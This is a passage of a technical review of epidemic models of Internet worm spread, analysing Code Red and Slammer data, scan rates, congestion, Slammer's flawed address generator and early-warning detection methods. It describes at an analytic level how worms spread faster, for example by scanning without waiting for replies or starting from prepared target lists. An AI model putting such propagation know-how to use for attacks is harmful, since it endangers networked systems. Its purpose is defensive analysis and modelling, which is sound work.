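The 100 two-factor runs never differed by more than 0.227% of the population, and Zou and colleagues concluded that a worm's spread is almost deterministic. The runs were this similar in large part because every early attempt reaches one of the million hosts and the attempts come at fixed intervals, so chance hardly affects the first few infections. In later simulations by Zou and colleagues, which used random scanning at varied speeds, the timing of the spread varied by nearly an hour.

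### Putting model time on the clock

The main evidence for the model is a graph comparing I(t) with the number of infected machines seen each hour, averaged across the Eichman and Goldsmith networks, from noon to midnight UTC. Zou and colleagues describe the match as quite good. They do not state how long one unit of model time lasts or how they scaled the model's peak of about 390,000 hosts to an observed peak of about 116,000 machines an hour.

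The unit matters, because it fixes the worm's speed. If the model is to start with the K of 1.8 per hour that Staniford fitted, one unit has to last 27 minutes. A unit of 20 minutes follows the rise and fall of the data better, but it implies a K of 2.4. The table compares both versions with Eichman's scans, after subtracting the background. Each column is a percentage of its own peak, and the timing of each curve is set to agree with the data in the hour from 16:00:

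| Hour (UTC) | Scans | SI, K = 1.8 | Two-factor, 27-minute unit | Two-factor, 20-minute unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 15:00 | 20 | 19 | 27 | 20 |
| 16:00 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 17:00 | 89 | 87 | 78 | 83 |
| 18:00 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 96 |
| 19:00 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 20:00 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 21:00 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| 22:00 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 87 |
| 23:00 | 86 | 100 | 92 | 80 |

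With the 27-minute unit, the two-factor model takes about three hours to climb from 20% to 89% of its peak, while the scans and the SI curve both take two. With the 20-minute unit, the climb is faster but still too slow, and the decline that follows is too steep. Over the ten hours, the 20-minute version is off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the SI curve. The two-factor model reproduces the decline in the last few hours, which the SI model cannot do, but it is somewhat less accurate during the rise.

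The two-factor curve is also easier to fit to data because, apart from the start time and the height, it has four adjustable parameters, while the SI curve has one. Zou and colleagues say they selected the parameters so that the solution would match the Code Red data, and that predicting future worms would require some way of determining them in advance. So nobody could have used the model on the morning of July 19 to forecast the worm's spread that evening.

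### Sixty per cent or nearly all

The two models differ most in how many vulnerable machines were left. Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had come close to saturation a few hours before midnight. Zou and colleagues read them as saying that almost all susceptible servers online were infected by about 19:00 UTC, and reply that the true figure was roughly 60%. (The earlier paper doesn't give that time. It mentions "1900 CDT", but as the equivalent of midnight UTC.) The 60% is the value of J at the peak of the two-factor solution, the sum of the 39% carrying the worm and the 21% already cleaned. It follows from the chosen parameters, and no one measured it.

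Each view implies a different vulnerable population, N. If the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable host, N is roughly CAIDA's count of 359,104. In the two-factor solution, J reaches 69–72% of N by midnight, depending on the time unit, so N is about 500,000 to 520,000. In 2003 Zou, Gong and Towsley, joined by Lixin Gao, took the saturation view. They set Code Red's vulnerable population at 360,000 because CAIDA had seen that many infected hosts, and did not mention the 60% figure.

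Eichman's second message provides direct evidence on this that doesn't depend on an epidemic model. It lists how many of the network's 65,536 addresses received at least one scan in each hour. Between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC, 60,881 did, so scans missed 7% of the addresses. If scans fall at random and each address gets *m* of them on average, the share missed is e^(−m), so 7% implies that *m* is about 2.6.

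| Hour (UTC) | Addresses scanned | Average tries per address |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 28,462 | 0.6 |
| 16:00 | 51,459 | 1.5 |
| 17:00 | 59,699 | 2.4 |
| 18:00 | 60,881 | 2.6 |

Over those four hours the worm tried each address about seven times on average. If Eichman's network was typical, as random scanning implies and Goldsmith's similar counts suggest, fewer than one in a thousand susceptible machines that stayed online and reachable would have escaped infection. Some attempts must have failed, but most would have had to fail to leave a quarter of the susceptible machines uninfected at 19:00, as in the two-factor solution. Near saturation is therefore a much better description of the machines that were switched on and reachable.

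The same numbers support the suspicion that Windows was sending each unanswered request three times. At 2.6 tries per address, Eichman's network received about 173,000 tries in the peak hour, but it logged 521,000 connection requests, about three times as many.

The worm could have saturated the machines online without finding every vulnerable machine. The August outbreak gives a separate estimate of how many machines were vulnerable in July. Its peak infection rate implied about 170,000 vulnerable hosts, and scaling that by the ratio of the two outbreaks' growth rates gives between 390,000 and 440,000 for July. The estimate from the worm's scanning code was 455,000. Both July estimates exceed CAIDA's count, but they are rough enough that the excess may not be real. If it is real, some of the missing machines were probably switched off. At 19:00 UTC it was four in the morning in Seoul, and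 Korea, China and Taiwan accounted for a fifth of the machines the worm infected.

### Why the scans fell

If Code Red had already infected nearly every reachable machine, removing an average of 4–5% of infected machines an hour from about 20:00 would be enough to explain the evening decline. In the two-factor model, owners clean 11–15% an hour, but new infections replace most of those machines. The hourly totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, which is another instance of the identifiability problem.

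Under the two-factor model's parameters, by midnight on July 19 owners had permanently cleaned roughly half or more of all the machines ever infected. In the patch survey by Moore and colleagues, which began on July 24, the patched share rose by an average of 1.5% a day to reach 32% at the end of the month. If those are percentage points, only about 21% of the infected machines had a patch when the survey began, five days after the outbreak. Blocking by Internet providers may have taken out others, but the model's permanent removal is far too fast.

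A more likely cause is that people switched off their computers when they went home, as in the daily cycle seen in August. Scans started falling at about 20:00 UTC, which is 4 p.m. in New York, and 44% of the infected machines were in the United States. Switching a machine off cleared the worm but left the machine susceptible the next morning, and neither the SI model nor the two-factor model includes this cycle. It would also explain the hosts that went quiet in the CAIDA data, as would dial-up users, who would have been counted as one lost machine and one new one whenever they reconnected under a different address.

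### Did congestion slow the worm?

Some reported incidents support the second factor. When a scan arrives for an unused address, the last router on the path sends a request over the local network to find the computer that owns it, and keeps a record while it waits for an answer. Zou and colleagues cite reports from Cisco, the router manufacturer, that these records filled the memory of some edge routers and forced them to restart. CAIDA also reports that printers, switches and DSL modems with web interfaces crashed or rebooted when the worm tried to infect them. The filter that cut off the main telescope's data was a response to congestion. At the peak, a block of 16.8 million addresses would have received about 37,000 connection requests a second.

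Ordinary networks had a much lighter load. Eichman's received about 145 requests a second. At 40 bytes each, the size Staniford and colleagues give, a dial-up modem line could have carried them. The trouble came from the number of unfamiliar addresses, and depended on how a site had arranged its routers. In August, after Code Red II had also begun to spread, Warner (2001) reported in *TCP session disconnection caused by Code Red?* that a campus with 130,000 addresses was receiving about 500 requests a second. Warner was replying to an operator who had heard that large sites with a single router were failing under the load.

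Evidence of trouble in the Internet's core is weaker. Zou and colleagues cite one group that found storms of messages during the Code Red and Nimda outbreaks in BGP, the system networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. They also cite a later study that found BGP had kept working well, and they leave open whether any storm took place.

None of this is close to the slowdown in the model, in which each infected host spreads the worm at 23% of its starting rate by the peak. If scanning had slowed by that much, the number of scans per visible machine should have fallen from about 4.6 to 3.3. The ratio can't go below three, because a machine appears in the hourly count only if it tries the network at least once, and each try brings three requests. At both sites the ratio stayed between 4.3 and 4.8 from 15:00 UTC to midnight, except in one hour when Eichman's count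 of machines dips by a fifth while the scans hold steady, probably because of a logging error.

In the model, the total number of scans would also have started falling well before the number of infected machines did, because it is proportional to I(1 − I/N)³, which is greatest when a quarter of all hosts are infected. But Zou and colleagues themselves observe that the two counts rose and fell together, and take this as a sign that either one can represent the worm's spread.

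Congestion could have gone unnoticed if routers failed mainly in front of vulnerable servers and not at the networks where people were counting scans. The worm would then have infected fewer servers without any visible change in its scanning. But the failures would have had to block most attempts on those servers, and there is no report of failures on that scale. For Code Red, the slowdown looks like a minor effect that fitting the model to the data made look large. Slammer, eighteen months later, is a much better example of congestion slowing a worm.

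### A model in discrete steps

Chen, Gao and Kwiat, in *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, kept the scan rate constant and changed other parts of the SI model. Their model advances in steps, each as long as one infection takes to complete. If n is the number infected at step i, s the scans each host sends per step, d the share of infections that owners clear without patching and p the share of machines they patch, then

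n(i+1) = (1 − d − p) n(i) + [(1 − p)^i N − n(i)] [1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^(s n(i))]

The first term is the number of hosts that remain infected. The second is the number of vulnerable hosts not yet infected, multiplied by the chance that at least one scan hits a given address. In this model, a machine that is cleared but not patched can be infected again. That fits Code Red, which a reboot could clear, better than the two-factor model does. Patching also removes machines that never had the worm.

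Chen and colleagues consider their version more accurate than the continuous one because, in theirs, a machine can't infect others until its own infection is complete, and two scans may hit the same target at once. The difference is large when a lot happens in one step. In one example, where each host infected five others per step and every infection lasted one step, the infected share settled at 47.5%, against 80% in the continuous model. For a fast worm that needed 30 seconds per infection, reaching 90% of vulnerable machines took about six minutes instead of five. For Code Red they set the step at one second, in which the infected population grows by about 0.02%, and the two models give practically identical results.

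The two-factor model's Code Red simulation assumed 500,000 vulnerable machines and two scans a second per host. Its curve had the right shape and levelled off near the CAIDA total, but the simulated worm spread too slowly. Those values give a growth rate, K, of about 0.84 per hour before removals. With removals included, the infected population doubles every 55 minutes, compared with 23 to 26 minutes for the real worm. Fourteen hours after its release, the simulated worm would have infected some 40,000 machines, while the real one had infected 359,000. The simulation was therefore useless for judging how long defenders had to respond.

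### Two general claims

Zou and colleagues drew two conclusions about worms in general from the two-factor model. One is that anyone who uses a traditional epidemic model for prediction "will always overestimate the spreading and damages". For given values of N and β₀, this nearly follows from the mathematics, since removing hosts and slowing the infection can only reduce the number of hosts the worm reaches, which makes the SI curve an upper limit.

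But a forecaster doesn't have those values and may estimate them too high or too low. Someone who took Code Red's plateau as the vulnerable population would have underestimated how many machines the worm could infect, if the two-factor account were right. Chance in the first few infections can also put a worm well ahead of its average curve. Over longer periods, newly installed machines can push infections above the SI curve, as may have happened with Code Red's monthly returns. The word "usually" would have been defensible for a single day's outbreak.

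The paper's other conclusion is that countermeasures will "eventually eliminate" viruses and worms. In the model, the infection has to die out because cleaned hosts never become vulnerable again and nobody installs a new machine, so the number of susceptible hosts can only fall. With the Code Red parameters, and without the programmed stop, the last infected host would be gone four or five days after the peak.

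Owners were much slower to patch than the model predicted, and many did so only after the worm restarted in August. In the model, protection depends on how many machines have ever been infected, so it would have continued at full speed through the quiet days before the restart. People seem to have responded while the worm was spreading and then lost interest.

Staniford and colleagues already described Internet worms as endemic in 2002. In the months after July 2001, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory confirmed attacks from 139,000 different Code Red hosts. Most worms may well die out, as Zou and colleagues say, but some of the largest, including Conficker, have not.

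## Slammer in 2003: correct early growth, then saturated networks

Network congestion probably had little effect on Code Red's spread, but it shaped most of the Slammer outbreak, as at least one sceptic had expected seventeen months before Slammer appeared.

The sceptic was answering an essay by Nicholas Weaver of the University of California, Berkeley, dated August 11, 2001 in UMBC AgentWeb's link directory, *Viruses and worms* (2005). Weaver argued that a worm with existing mechanisms and a better way of finding targets could infect every vulnerable machine on the Internet in 15 minutes. He called this a "Warhol worm", a name Science News traced to Andy Warhol's line about everyone being famous for 15 minutes. Five days later, Staniford (2001), in *Flash Worms*, cut the time to thirty seconds for a carefully prepared worm and told readers to expect such trouble in the next year or two.

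Dyson (2001), in *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?*, replied the next day that such a worm would fill the first network it hit with traffic, slowing its spread to all the others. Dyson also cited firewalls, slow computers, dead addresses and programming errors, and expected them together to stretch the 15 minutes at least tenfold.

In their 2002 paper, Staniford and colleagues simulated the idea with 300,000 vulnerable machines and two ways to make the worm spread faster. The first was to try new addresses without waiting for earlier ones to answer. Each copy could then scan as fast as its connection allowed, which meant more than 100 scans a second even on a poor line. The second was to prepare in advance and coordinate the copies, which could shorten the slow start and avoid duplicated effort. Faster scanning alone shortened the simulated outbreak to under an hour, and the two methods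 together shortened it to roughly 15 minutes.

Slammer needed only faster scanning to spread quickly. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Weaver, Staniford and colleagues found no sign that it had started from a prepared list of targets or used any other method to speed its spread. Slammer had about a quarter as many vulnerable hosts as the simulated worm, but each infected host scanned about 40 times as fast, so the growth rate K was about ten times as high.

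The forecast was good. It had the right order of magnitude for the time, the right mechanism and, in Staniford's message, roughly the right date, though it did not name the software or the number of victims. By 2004, nobody had reported a thirty-second worm. That year, Staniford, Moore and colleagues concluded in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* that the thirty-second estimate was far too long. Dyson's objection implied a time of two and a half hours, but Slammer took about ten minutes. Dyson was right, however, that the worm would interfere with its own spread, a possibility that the 2002 paper had mentioned briefly and described as difficult to analyse.

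### Sending without waiting

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had been available since July 2002.

Code Red's threads spent most of their time waiting for addresses to answer. Slammer did not have to wait because it used UDP, a protocol that lets a program send a packet without first setting up a connection. The whole worm, including the code for its attack, was 376 bytes long and fit in a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine sent copies of this packet to random addresses as fast as its network connection allowed.

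Weaver and colleagues estimated that a machine with an upload speed of one megabit a second could send about 280 scans a second, and one with 100 megabits about 28,000. The highest rate they observed directly was 26,000 scans a second. They estimated an average of about 4,000 during early growth, compared with roughly six for Code Red.

This makes K harder to work out in advance. Slammer's program, unlike Code Red's, contains no constants that set a minimum scan rate, because the speed of its loop depended on the victim's connection. A forecaster would have needed to know how many SQL servers remained unpatched and how fast their Internet links were.

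The main measurements, which vary in reliability, come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, a team that included all three of the 2002 forecasters. They reported that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million scans a second. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts, at least 75,000 machines.

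### Why the host count is a minimum

The team recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. The true number was larger because an error in the worm kept many copies from probing the monitored networks.

Slammer calculated each new address *x'* from the previous one, *x*:

x' = (214,013 x + b) mod 2³²

This is a standard way to generate random numbers with little computation, and it works reasonably well if the constant *b* is well chosen. The worm's author made more than one mistake in setting *b*, and its value was always a multiple of four. Since 214,013 is one more than a multiple of four, the remainder when *x* is divided by four never changes. That remainder is the last two bits of *x*, which are part of the first of the four numbers in an IP address. Each copy could therefore reach at most a quarter of the address space, and many copies repeated much shorter sequences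 of addresses.

The monitors covered only 1/16,384 of all addresses. A typical copy sent something like 1.3 million scans in half an hour, so about 80 would have landed on a monitor if its addresses had been truly random. The main difficulty was that a copy whose loop of addresses skipped the monitored blocks would never have shown up, however long anyone waited. Moore and colleagues do not estimate how many copies the monitors missed.

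The same error distorts the measurement of total scans much less. Each copy took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since the machine had booted, which differed on nearly every machine. The chance of starting in a given loop was proportional to the loop's length, so over tens of thousands of copies, every address was about equally likely to receive a scan. The total is therefore a fair measure of activity once the worm was widespread. In the first seconds, when only a handful of copies were running, the total depended heavily on which loops they were in.

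### How good is the 90% figure?

Nobody knew how many hosts were vulnerable, so the figure of 90% infected was inferred from the share of addresses the worm had scanned. If it had scanned 90% of all addresses, it had presumably found about 90% of the vulnerable machines. Weaver and colleagues say they could estimate the infected fraction but not the total number of vulnerable hosts.

The scan rate supports the inference well. At 55 million scans a second, an address receives one scan every 78 seconds on average. By the formula used for Code Red's coverage, the worm needed an average of 2.3 scans per address to reach 90% of addresses, which takes three minutes at full rate. Moore and colleagues allow a little more than ten minutes, which seems very cautious. Between the third and tenth minutes alone, the average address would have received more than five scans, leaving about 0.5% of addresses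 unscanned.

The calculation assumes that vulnerable servers were as easy to reach as the monitored addresses, but some were behind links that other infected machines had already filled. Even so, the ten-minute figure would fall below 90% only if congestion had dropped more than half of the scans aimed at vulnerable hosts, beyond the losses already reflected in the monitors' counts. Losses that high are possible at some sites but unlikely at most.

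### Checking the speed

With 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable hosts,

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.07 per second, or 4.2 per minute

The doubling time is then 9.9 seconds, close to the published 8.5, though the published figure looks like an arithmetic error.

Moore and colleagues estimated K from several data sets at 7 per minute, plus or minus 1, and gave the equivalent doubling time as 8.5 seconds. Sixty divided by seven is 8.6, so they seem to have reported 1/K, as they may also have done for Code Red's 37 minutes. The doubling time is ln 2/K, which is 5.9 seconds for a K of 7. If both figures contain this mistake, their statement that Slammer was about two orders of magnitude faster than Code Red still holds.

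| Basis of the estimate | K per minute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scans a second, 75,000 hosts | 4.2 | 9.9 seconds |
| 4,700 scans a second, 75,000 hosts | 4.9 | 8.4 seconds |
| Published doubling time, taken literally | 4.9 | 8.5 seconds |
| Fit to one set of probe counts | 6.7 | 6.2 seconds |
| Estimate from several data sets | 7 ± 1 | 5.2–6.9 seconds |

The 4,700 figure is an average from Staniford and colleagues' traces of 13 infected machines at a national laboratory and 33 on a university campus. It is based on outgoing traffic, which the random number error does not distort. Both sites probably had better connections than most, which raises the figure, but the infected machines at each site shared its link, which lowers it.

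If the fits are right, the worm grew about 60% faster than the scan rate and host count imply. There may have been more hosts than counted. At 4,000 scans a second, a growth rate K of 6.7 per minute requires about 120,000 vulnerable machines, which is possible because everyone agrees that the count of 75,000 is too low. Alternatively, hosts may have scanned faster at the very start, before they had to share links. With 75,000 hosts, about 6,400 scans a second would produce the same growth. As with Code Red, the scan rate and host count can't be determined separately from the growth rate, which depends only on their product.

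An estimate within a factor of two is still good for a worm this fast, and the SI model described the early spread well. But the model needed the host count, which became available only afterwards.

### The curve that stopped halfway

The fitted K of 6.7 comes from data collected by DShield, a project that pools intrusion reports from many networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* plots the worm's probes in two-second samples against an SI curve with a midpoint at 9 seconds past 05:30, a peak of 2,050 probes and a constant background of 28. According to Weaver and colleagues, the data follow the curve closely for about 40 seconds, then abruptly level off.

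The vertical axis of the published plot ends at 1,100, so the number of probes levelled off at no more than about half the fitted peak. In the SI model, growth is fastest near half the peak, which is about where the observed growth stopped.

The peak of 2,050 is an extrapolation, so we can't conclude that congestion removed exactly half of the scans. During exponential growth, a curve with twice the peak and a midpoint six seconds later looks almost the same. The two curves differ clearly only in the last ten seconds or so before the data go flat, so both the peak and the midpoint have to be estimated from those few noisy samples.

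The loss is clearer in scans per host. At the early average of 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 infected hosts would have sent 300 million scans a second, or nearly a terabit of traffic per second. The total estimated from the monitors was a little over 55 million scans a second, or about 730 per host, a fall of more than 80%. The true fall was larger if the worm had infected more machines than the monitors detected.

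Growth levelled off mostly because local links filled up. All the machines at a company or university typically share a link to the rest of the Internet, and one infected server with a fast network card could often fill it. A second infected server behind the same link then added almost nothing to the number of scans that got out. *Inside the Slammer Worm* also attributes part of the levelling off to networks that shut down under the load. The equipment that crashed included several switches in Berkeley's computer science department.

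Slammer's scan counts levelled off while most vulnerable servers were still uninfected. Level counts had been a fairly good sign that Code Red was running out of machines to infect, but the same inference would have been wrong for Slammer.

### Could the plateau be an artefact?

Slammer may have kept accelerating after its traffic exceeded what the monitors could record. Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, suspected that this had distorted the best early data, which came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. From those data, they put the worm's peak at 80 million scans a second across the whole Internet. If the Wisconsin network was a /8, it was receiving one gigabit of traffic a second at that peak, exactly the capacity of a common type of link. They thought it very unlikely that the worm had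 stopped accelerating at that rate by coincidence.

Their general point is sound. When they examined the 2004 Witty worm, they found that the 100-megabit link to CAIDA's telescope filled up about 800 seconds into the data. Simply scaling up the telescope's counts gave a maximum of 3 million scans a second for the whole Internet. To correct for the lost packets, they took machines that had appeared before the congestion, assumed that each kept sending at a constant rate, and used their missing packets to estimate the loss for other machines on similar routes. The corrected rate after 75 minutes was 10 million scans a second.

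For Slammer, the argument depends on the Wisconsin network having been a /8, but the 2003 article suggests it was smaller. According to the article, all the monitors together covered 1/16,384 of the address space. At that coverage, eighty million scans a second would have brought in only about 16 megabits a second, far too little to fill a gigabit link. Moore and colleagues also report that every data set with known coverage confirmed the total rate, which a bottleneck at one site cannot explain.

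A monitor counts only the scans that reach it. Infected machines certainly sent more than 55 million scans a second, and many of the packets never left the sender's building. These uncounted scans have only a limited effect on models of the spread, because a scan that is lost on the way can't infect a machine.

### Infected networks instead of infected hosts

Weaver, Hamadeh, Kesidis and Paxson explored this effect in 2004 with a scaled-down simulation of the outbreak, small enough to reconstruct on a test network. In one version, every cluster of vulnerable hosts was the same size and had its own link with limited bandwidth. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* (Kesidis, Hamadeh and Jiwasurat, 2005) replaced the simulation with equations. *PSU worm modeling and emulation project* (Kesidis, 2005) gives the equations in full.

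Suppose there are M separate networks, each with C vulnerable hosts and one link to an Internet core that never becomes congested. The first infected host in a network fills that network's link, so the network sends out σ scans a second from then on, however many of its hosts are infected. Infections within a network are rare enough to ignore.

Let yᵢ be the number of networks with exactly *i* infected hosts, and Y the number with at least one. All infected networks together send σY scans a second. A network with *i* infected hosts has C − i left to infect, so each scan has a chance of (C − i)/2³² of adding one. With βᵢ = σ(C − i)/2³², the equations are:

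dy₀/dt = −β₀ y₀ Y

dyᵢ/dt = (βᵢ₋₁ yᵢ₋₁ − βᵢ yᵢ) Y, for i from 1 to C − 1

dy_C/dt = β_(C−1) y_(C−1) Y

Each network moves up one step at a time, from no infected hosts to C. Adding up all the equations except the first gives

dY/dt = β₀ Y (M − Y)

which is the logistic equation of the SI model again, except that it now counts infected networks.

The number of infected hosts follows a different curve. Every vulnerable host runs the same risk, so when a share *a* of them has the worm, a network of C hosts has escaped entirely with probability (1 − a)^C. The total scan rate is therefore

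S = σ M [1 − (1 − a)^C]

Kesidis chose three parameters to match the Slammer data: a σ of 15,000 scans a second, 18 vulnerable hosts per network and 4,099 networks, or about 73,800 hosts altogether. With those values, the formula gives:

| Vulnerable hosts infected | Scan rate as a share of its maximum | Scans per second per infected host |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 13,800 |
| 5% | 60% | 10,000 |
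| 10% | 85% | 7,100 |
| 20% | 98% | 4,100 |
| 50% | 100% | 1,700 |
| 100% | 100% | 830 |

Scanning has almost reached its maximum when a fifth of the vulnerable hosts are infected. The worm then infects the remaining four-fifths without visibly changing the traffic. This reproduces the feature that the SI model could not, and the maximum of 61 million scans a second agrees well with the measurements.

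*A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms* (2008), the journal version, reports that the model accurately represents Slammer's total scan rate. This is fair for the height of the plateau, but the modelled scan rate rises too fast, at least with the parameters that Kesidis lists. They give an initial K of 15.5 per minute, or a doubling time of 2.7 seconds, more than twice as fast as any estimate from the data. Starting from one infected server, the model reaches 99% of the maximum scan rate in 50 seconds, while the real worm took about three minutes.

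The problem is the starting rate of 15,000 scans a second, nearly four times the measured early average. Kesidis fitted it to estimates of scans per infected host, but cautions that those estimates fluctuate mainly because extrapolation magnifies measurement error. Slammer's short loops make such estimates especially unreliable, which is why Staniford and colleagues declined to use incoming scan rates. A lower σ of 6,400, with about 9,600 networks of just under eight vulnerable hosts each, would keep the same plateau and reduce K to 6.7, matching the DShield fit. It would also lengthen the climb to about two minutes. The model's structure therefore looks right despite the apparent errors in its published numbers.

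Some of the remaining difference probably comes from treating all networks alike. Real networks ranged from a single server on a slow line to a large campus, so their links would have filled at different times and growth in the scan rate would have slowed more gradually. Kesidis describes an extension that uses routing data to sort networks into classes with different numbers of vulnerable hosts, and says it matches both the total scan rate and the rate per host.

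### Where the bottleneck was

In *Distributed Worm Simulation with a Realistic Internet Model*, Wei, Mirkovic and Swany (2005) also reproduced the plateau, but their simulation put the congestion on the links between autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet. They built a map of these systems and gave each link a capacity. When ordinary and worm traffic together exceeded a link's capacity, the simulation dropped packets in proportion to the excess. When the traffic exceeded twice the capacity, the simulation could also disable the link to imitate a router failure.

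With 75,000 vulnerable hosts each sending 4,000 scans a second once infected, the version with router failures reached a total of 80 million scans a second after about 300 seconds, which Wei and colleagues describe as a match with the measurements. They had few measurements of link capacity, so they sorted networks into small, medium and large, guessed a standard capacity for each pairing of sizes, and tried three sets of guesses. For a link between two medium-sized networks, the guesses ranged from 89 to 1,866 megabits a second. Much lower capacities delayed the outbreak by about five minutes, half the time the real worm took to infect nearly all vulnerable hosts. Because the capacities were so uncertain, the agreement is weak evidence that links between networks were the bottleneck.

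Reports of the day's failures suggest that the bottleneck was in the access links rather than the backbones. Weaver and colleagues found that Internet backbones generally kept up, and that several of their monitors continued to receive packets at the full rate. Many individual sites, however, lost their connections because of their own outgoing traffic, often with only a few infected machines inside, as the coupled model describes. The total scan rate alone cannot show which kind of bottleneck occurred, because either would flatten it.

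Ignoring congestion hurt the SI model's prediction of Slammer's timing more than its prediction of the final size. Without congestion, a worm with a K between 4.2 and 6.7 per minute would go from one host to 90% of 75,000 in two to three minutes. Congestion stretched that to perhaps six minutes and certainly distorted the growth curve. But even the reduced flow of scans was enough to hit nearly every address several times, so congestion saved few machines, and the model's prediction that all vulnerable hosts would be infected was still close to correct.

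### Too late to filter

Network operators reacted quickly by human standards. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and went to UDP port 1434, which hardly any essential traffic used, so operators could block them with little disruption. Many sites had filters within an hour. Weaver and colleagues estimated that a substantial response began after two to three hours, while it was still Friday night in the United States.

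At the measured scan rate, the average address had received more than 40 scans by the end of the first hour, so almost no vulnerable machines were left to protect. This strongly supports the conclusion of *Inside the Slammer Worm* that filtering relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

Only one of the two factors that Zou, Gong and Towsley had added to the SI model, the falling infection rate, affected how Slammer spread. Their formula for it would still have failed, because it makes total scanning peak and then collapse. Slammer's scanning rose to a plateau and stayed near it until people began to filter the traffic. As more hosts shared a link's fixed bandwidth, each got less of it, but the total traffic that got through did not shrink.

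Moore and colleagues predicted from Slammer's speed that a similarly fast worm could infect a population of about 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Attackers had seen little point in writing scanning worms for software with fewer vulnerable machines than that, because a random scan would so rarely find one. The SI model gives an even shorter time, about 11 minutes to infect 90% of 20,000 hosts if each infected host sends 4,000 scans a second. The Witty worm partly tested the forecast in March 2004. Its hosts scanned far more slowly than Slammer's, but it had a prepared list of first victims to compensate. Wei and Mirkovic found 11,326 infected machines in the first 75 minutes of telescope data.

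## Forecasting a worm while it spreads, 2003 to 2008

A forecast made in the first minutes of an outbreak has to rely on a few noisy counts, taken long before the worm's growth slows. In 2003, Zou and colleagues proposed a way to automate such forecasts. Networks across the Internet would report scans of their unused addresses to a central warning system, which would keep re-estimating the worm's growth rate.

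### Growth from the first scans

Their method uses a Kalman filter, a procedure for updating an estimate each time a noisy new measurement arrives. Let y_t be the number of scans the monitors receive in minute t, and α the growth rate K expressed per minute. In one-minute steps, the SI model gives

y_t = (1 + α) y_(t−1) − (β/δ) y_(t−1)² + noise

where β is α/N and δ is the number of scans the monitors receive per infected host. Each minute, the filter predicts the next count, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimates by part of the error. It can estimate α without knowing δ, so it needs neither the worm's scan rate nor the size of the telescope. A burst of ordinary scanning may be large, but it does not keep growing by the same proportion, so α settles at a positive value only if there is a worm.

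The squared term depends on N, the number of vulnerable hosts, but early in an outbreak it is lost in the noise. Zou and colleagues therefore rearranged the formula for K:

N = 2³² α / r

Here r is the scan rate per minute, measured from the outgoing traffic of networks with infected machines inside.

They tested the method on a simulated Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten of them infected at the start, and monitors covering about a million addresses. The filter switched on after scans had exceeded twice the normal background for three consecutive minutes. In one run this happened at minute 128, when roughly 430 machines would have been infected, judging by the growth rate. The estimate of α had steadied by the time 1–2% of the population was infected, but it was still very rough.

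In a simulated Slammer outbreak, the estimate steadied after 45 seconds, at 1% infection, but it was too high. The paper attributes this to treating growth as a series of steps. A worm with a growth rate K of 0.093 per second grows by 9.8% in one second and 59% in five, so the filter overestimates K by 5% with one-second counts and 27% with five-second counts. Using ln(1 + α) instead of α, the estimated fractional growth per step, would remove the error.

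The tests simulated both outbreaks with the SI model that the filter assumes, so they could not show whether a real worm would grow steadily enough for the method to work. They also used favourable background noise, taken from Dave Goldsmith's network, which normally received about 110 stray scans an hour. Ken Eichman's network, of the same size, was receiving about 13,300 an hour before Code Red took off. The count there would not have doubled until the worm's scanning had reached 2.6% of its eventual plateau, so the filter would have switched on later in the outbreak than the point at which the simulated estimates steadied.

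A single site is much less likely to get an early warning. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, Rohloff and Başar (2008) gave an optimal statistical test the exact parameters of the worm and the noise. The test still could not detect a worm like Code Red before 10% of hosts were infected unless its false alarm rate was around 10% or higher. Their example network had only 15 unused addresses, which would receive about one worm scan and 75 stray packets an hour when 10% of hosts were infected.

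Monitor placement also matters if the worm does not choose addresses uniformly. *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2005), an extended version of the work, found that monitored addresses should be spread as widely as possible to catch a worm such as Blaster, which scanned addresses in sequence.

### How chance shifts the curve

Two releases of the same worm can reach the halfway point of their spread at quite different times. Nicol (2006), in *The Impact of Stochastic Variance on Worm Propagation and Detection*, traced most of this variation to the time gaps between the first few infections. Nicol checked a simple model of those gaps against a detailed simulation of Code Red's scanning, and warned against testing defences with models that leave out chance.

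The mathematics in Rohloff and Başar's paper shows why the first infections matter so much. While i hosts are infected and nearly all the others are still susceptible, the wait for the next infection is random, with a mean of 1/(Ki) and a variance of 1/(Ki)². For a worm that starts with i₀ hosts, the variance of the time it takes to become widespread is therefore about

(1/K²) [1/i₀² + 1/(i₀ + 1)² + 1/(i₀ + 2)² + …]

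With one starting host, the sum is π²/6. The wait for the very first infection contributes 61% of it, and the first ten waits contribute 94%. The standard deviation is then 1.28/K, and it falls quickly if more hosts are infected at the start:

| Hosts infected at the start | Code Red (K = 1.8 per hour) | Slammer (K = 6.7 per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 11 minutes | 3 seconds |
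| 100 | 3 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 0.3 seconds |

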